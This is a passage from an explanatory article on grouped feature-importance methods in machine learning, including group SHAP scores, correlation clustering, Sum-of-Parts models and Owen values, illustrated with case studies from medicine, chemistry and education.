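Bosschieter and colleagues propose this for generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature and sometimes include terms for pairs. The alternative is to add up the members' individual importance scores, each of which is already an average of absolute values. They call this flawed because it inflates the importance of large groups.

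Suppose a model has overfitted 100 useless features, and each adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. Their individual scores add up to 10, but Bosschieter and colleagues' formula gives the group an importance of only about 0.8, because most of the contributions within a case cancel. A single useful feature that contributes 2 or −2 would rank above the group under this formula, but below it if the individual scores were summed. A larger group of useless features would still score higher under the formula, with 400 of them scoring about 1.6.

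Cancellation can also hide real effects. Bosschieter and colleagues give the example of age, which raises the risk of a disease, and medication, which lowers it. Older people tend to take more medication, so a group containing both could look unimportant even if each has a large effect. In their simulation of two opposing features, the group's importance approached zero as the correlation approached 1.

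The first case study used 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents to predict negative valence, a measure of fear, anxiety, sadness and related feelings. The 154 features covered brain scans, sleep, personality, life events and other topics. Five of the nine groups were more important than the best single feature, emotional stability. The life events and trauma group ranked first, although only five of its features were among the top 20. Many of its features were highly correlated, so each received a small share of the credit.

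Unsurprisingly, a group with many features can outrank a single feature, so random groups of the same size would have been a useful comparison. The groups were also partly redundant. A model trained on the top three was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine, even though the other six had substantial importance scores.

The second case study predicted deaths within 90 days of a hip replacement among 105,336 patients in Pennsylvania. A group of community features, including local income, education and internet access, was about eight times as important as race and more important than age and sex combined.

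The comparison between community and race needs caution. The models in this study split a shared signal evenly between highly correlated features, and the paper lists eight kinds of community measure. If race and eight community features all carried the same signal, the community group would get eight times as much credit as race only because it has eight columns. The real features surely aren't that similar, but the ratio alone can't show that community matters eight times as much.

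### Groups from prior knowledge and from clustering

Groups based on pathways, questionnaire topics or types of medical record are easy to name and explain. However, the features in each group are not necessarily correlated, and correlated features may end up in different groups, as race and local income probably did. Clustering avoids this by grouping features that are correlated in the data.

In *Machine learning for smell*, Fichtelmann and Westermayr (2026) used clustering to explain a model that predicts how strongly a molecule smells. Their dataset described 2,393 molecules with 217 chemical descriptors, many of them highly correlated. The algorithm started with each descriptor on its own and merged similar ones up to a correlation threshold of 0.75, which produced 131 groups. At least 45 of these must have contained a single descriptor, since 131 groups with two or more members would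 need at least 262 descriptors, 45 more than there were.

They chose 0.75 because it gave the highest silhouette score, a measure of how clearly groups are separated. For each feature, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A score of 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means that the feature lies on a border. The average was 0.33, the score of a feature that is only 1.5 times as far from the nearest other group as from its own.

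By convention, a feature alone in its group scores 0, so the larger groups must have averaged at least 0.42, which is still modest. Since no other threshold the analysts tried did better, the descriptors probably don't fall into clearly separate families, and a slightly different threshold or set of molecules could move some of them to another group. The groups are a reasonable way to shorten a list of 217 descriptors, but their boundaries depend partly on the analysts' choices.

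The leading groups described polarity, molecular weight, and molecular shape. This makes physical sense, because a molecule has to evaporate and cross the mucus in the nose before anyone can smell it. But Fichtelmann and Westermayr added up absolute SHAP values, so groups with many descriptors had an advantage.

*The global structure of classroom social networks predicts academic and psychosocial adjustment* (Neuendorf, Masuda and Murayama, 2026) takes 314 measures of the social networks in 1,433 German classrooms and groups them in two ways, by type of relationship and by correlation. The first grouping showed that the network of who asks whom for help was important for predicting mathematics achievement. The second pointed more specifically to whether high-achieving students were popular within that network.

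That cluster had only seven kinds of measure, so a small group can rank highly even when an analyst adds up absolute values, as Neuendorf and colleagues did. The largest cluster, with 26, ranked highest for social integration in the friendship and rejection networks, and its size may have helped. The group scores also didn't show whether a cluster raised or lowered the prediction, so the researchers had to go back to the individual features.

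Arranging features in a tree of groups avoids having to choose a single grouping threshold. Miroshnikov and colleagues build the tree using a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, then divide credit at each branch. The resulting credit still depends on the shape of the tree.

### Groups from the model itself

Other methods look for groups in the model instead of the data. *Shapley Sets* (2023) splits a model's function into parts that don't interact. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to find pixels whose effects on an image classifier depend on one another, then merges them into larger sets. These groups can be quite different from groups of correlated features. In the model ½x₁ + ½x₂, the features don't interact, so both methods would keep them apart even if they were exact copies of each other.

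A network can also learn the groups during training. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, add two components to an existing network. One component produces several masks, each of which keeps only some of the features, and the network makes a separate prediction yᵢ from each masked input. The other gives each prediction a weight cᵢ, and many of the weights can be zero. The final output is

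y = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + c_G y_G

Once the masks and weights are fixed, each term depends only on the features that its mask keeps, so the explanation shows exactly how the groups' predictions combine.

You et al. justify the design with a result about products of binary features, such as f = x₁x₂x₃. Individual scores can't match the effect of every possible removal, as with the saturated function, but one score for the whole set can if it counts only when all three features are present. They show that, for up to 20 features, the total error of individual scores grows exponentially with the number of features. But the number of possible removals also grows exponentially, and the average error per removal falls from about 0.27 with five features to 0.18 with 20, by their formula. The result also concerns features that interact, although the paper describes them as correlated.

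In *Sum-of-Parts Models*, an earlier version of the paper, You and colleagues report that the design lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 91.6% to 88.8%. It narrowly scored best of seven methods when the researchers inserted the most important pixels first. When they deleted those pixels first, it scored 0.39, compared with 0.24 for integrated gradients (lower is better). You and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to find every relevant feature. If one gene in a correlated group is enough for an accurate prediction, the learned groups need not include the others.

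### What group scores leave out

Changing the groups can change a feature's credit even if the model and the input stay the same. In f = x₁x₂x₃, x₃ gets ⅓ without groups. Its Owen value is ½ if x₁ and x₂ form a group, but ¼ if x₂ and x₃ do. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

A group's score also doesn't show which of its features the model uses. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues explained the predicted risk of a claim with three groups of features: personal information, track record and car information. For a 37-year-old father, track record raised the prediction considerably. He had made a claim, had ten penalty points and had once lost his licence, but the group's score doesn't give their separate effects.

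The Owen value would divide the credit among them, but that brings back the choice between interventional and conditional values within the group.

Grouping alone also can't give credit to information that a network didn't use. If the 249 unused features in the simplicity-bias experiment were put into one group, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and interventional Shapley values would still give that group essentially zero credit. Conditional groupShapley would give it about half the credit for the predicted class, because those features also determine the label. A researcher would then know that the group is informative, but not that the network didn't use it.
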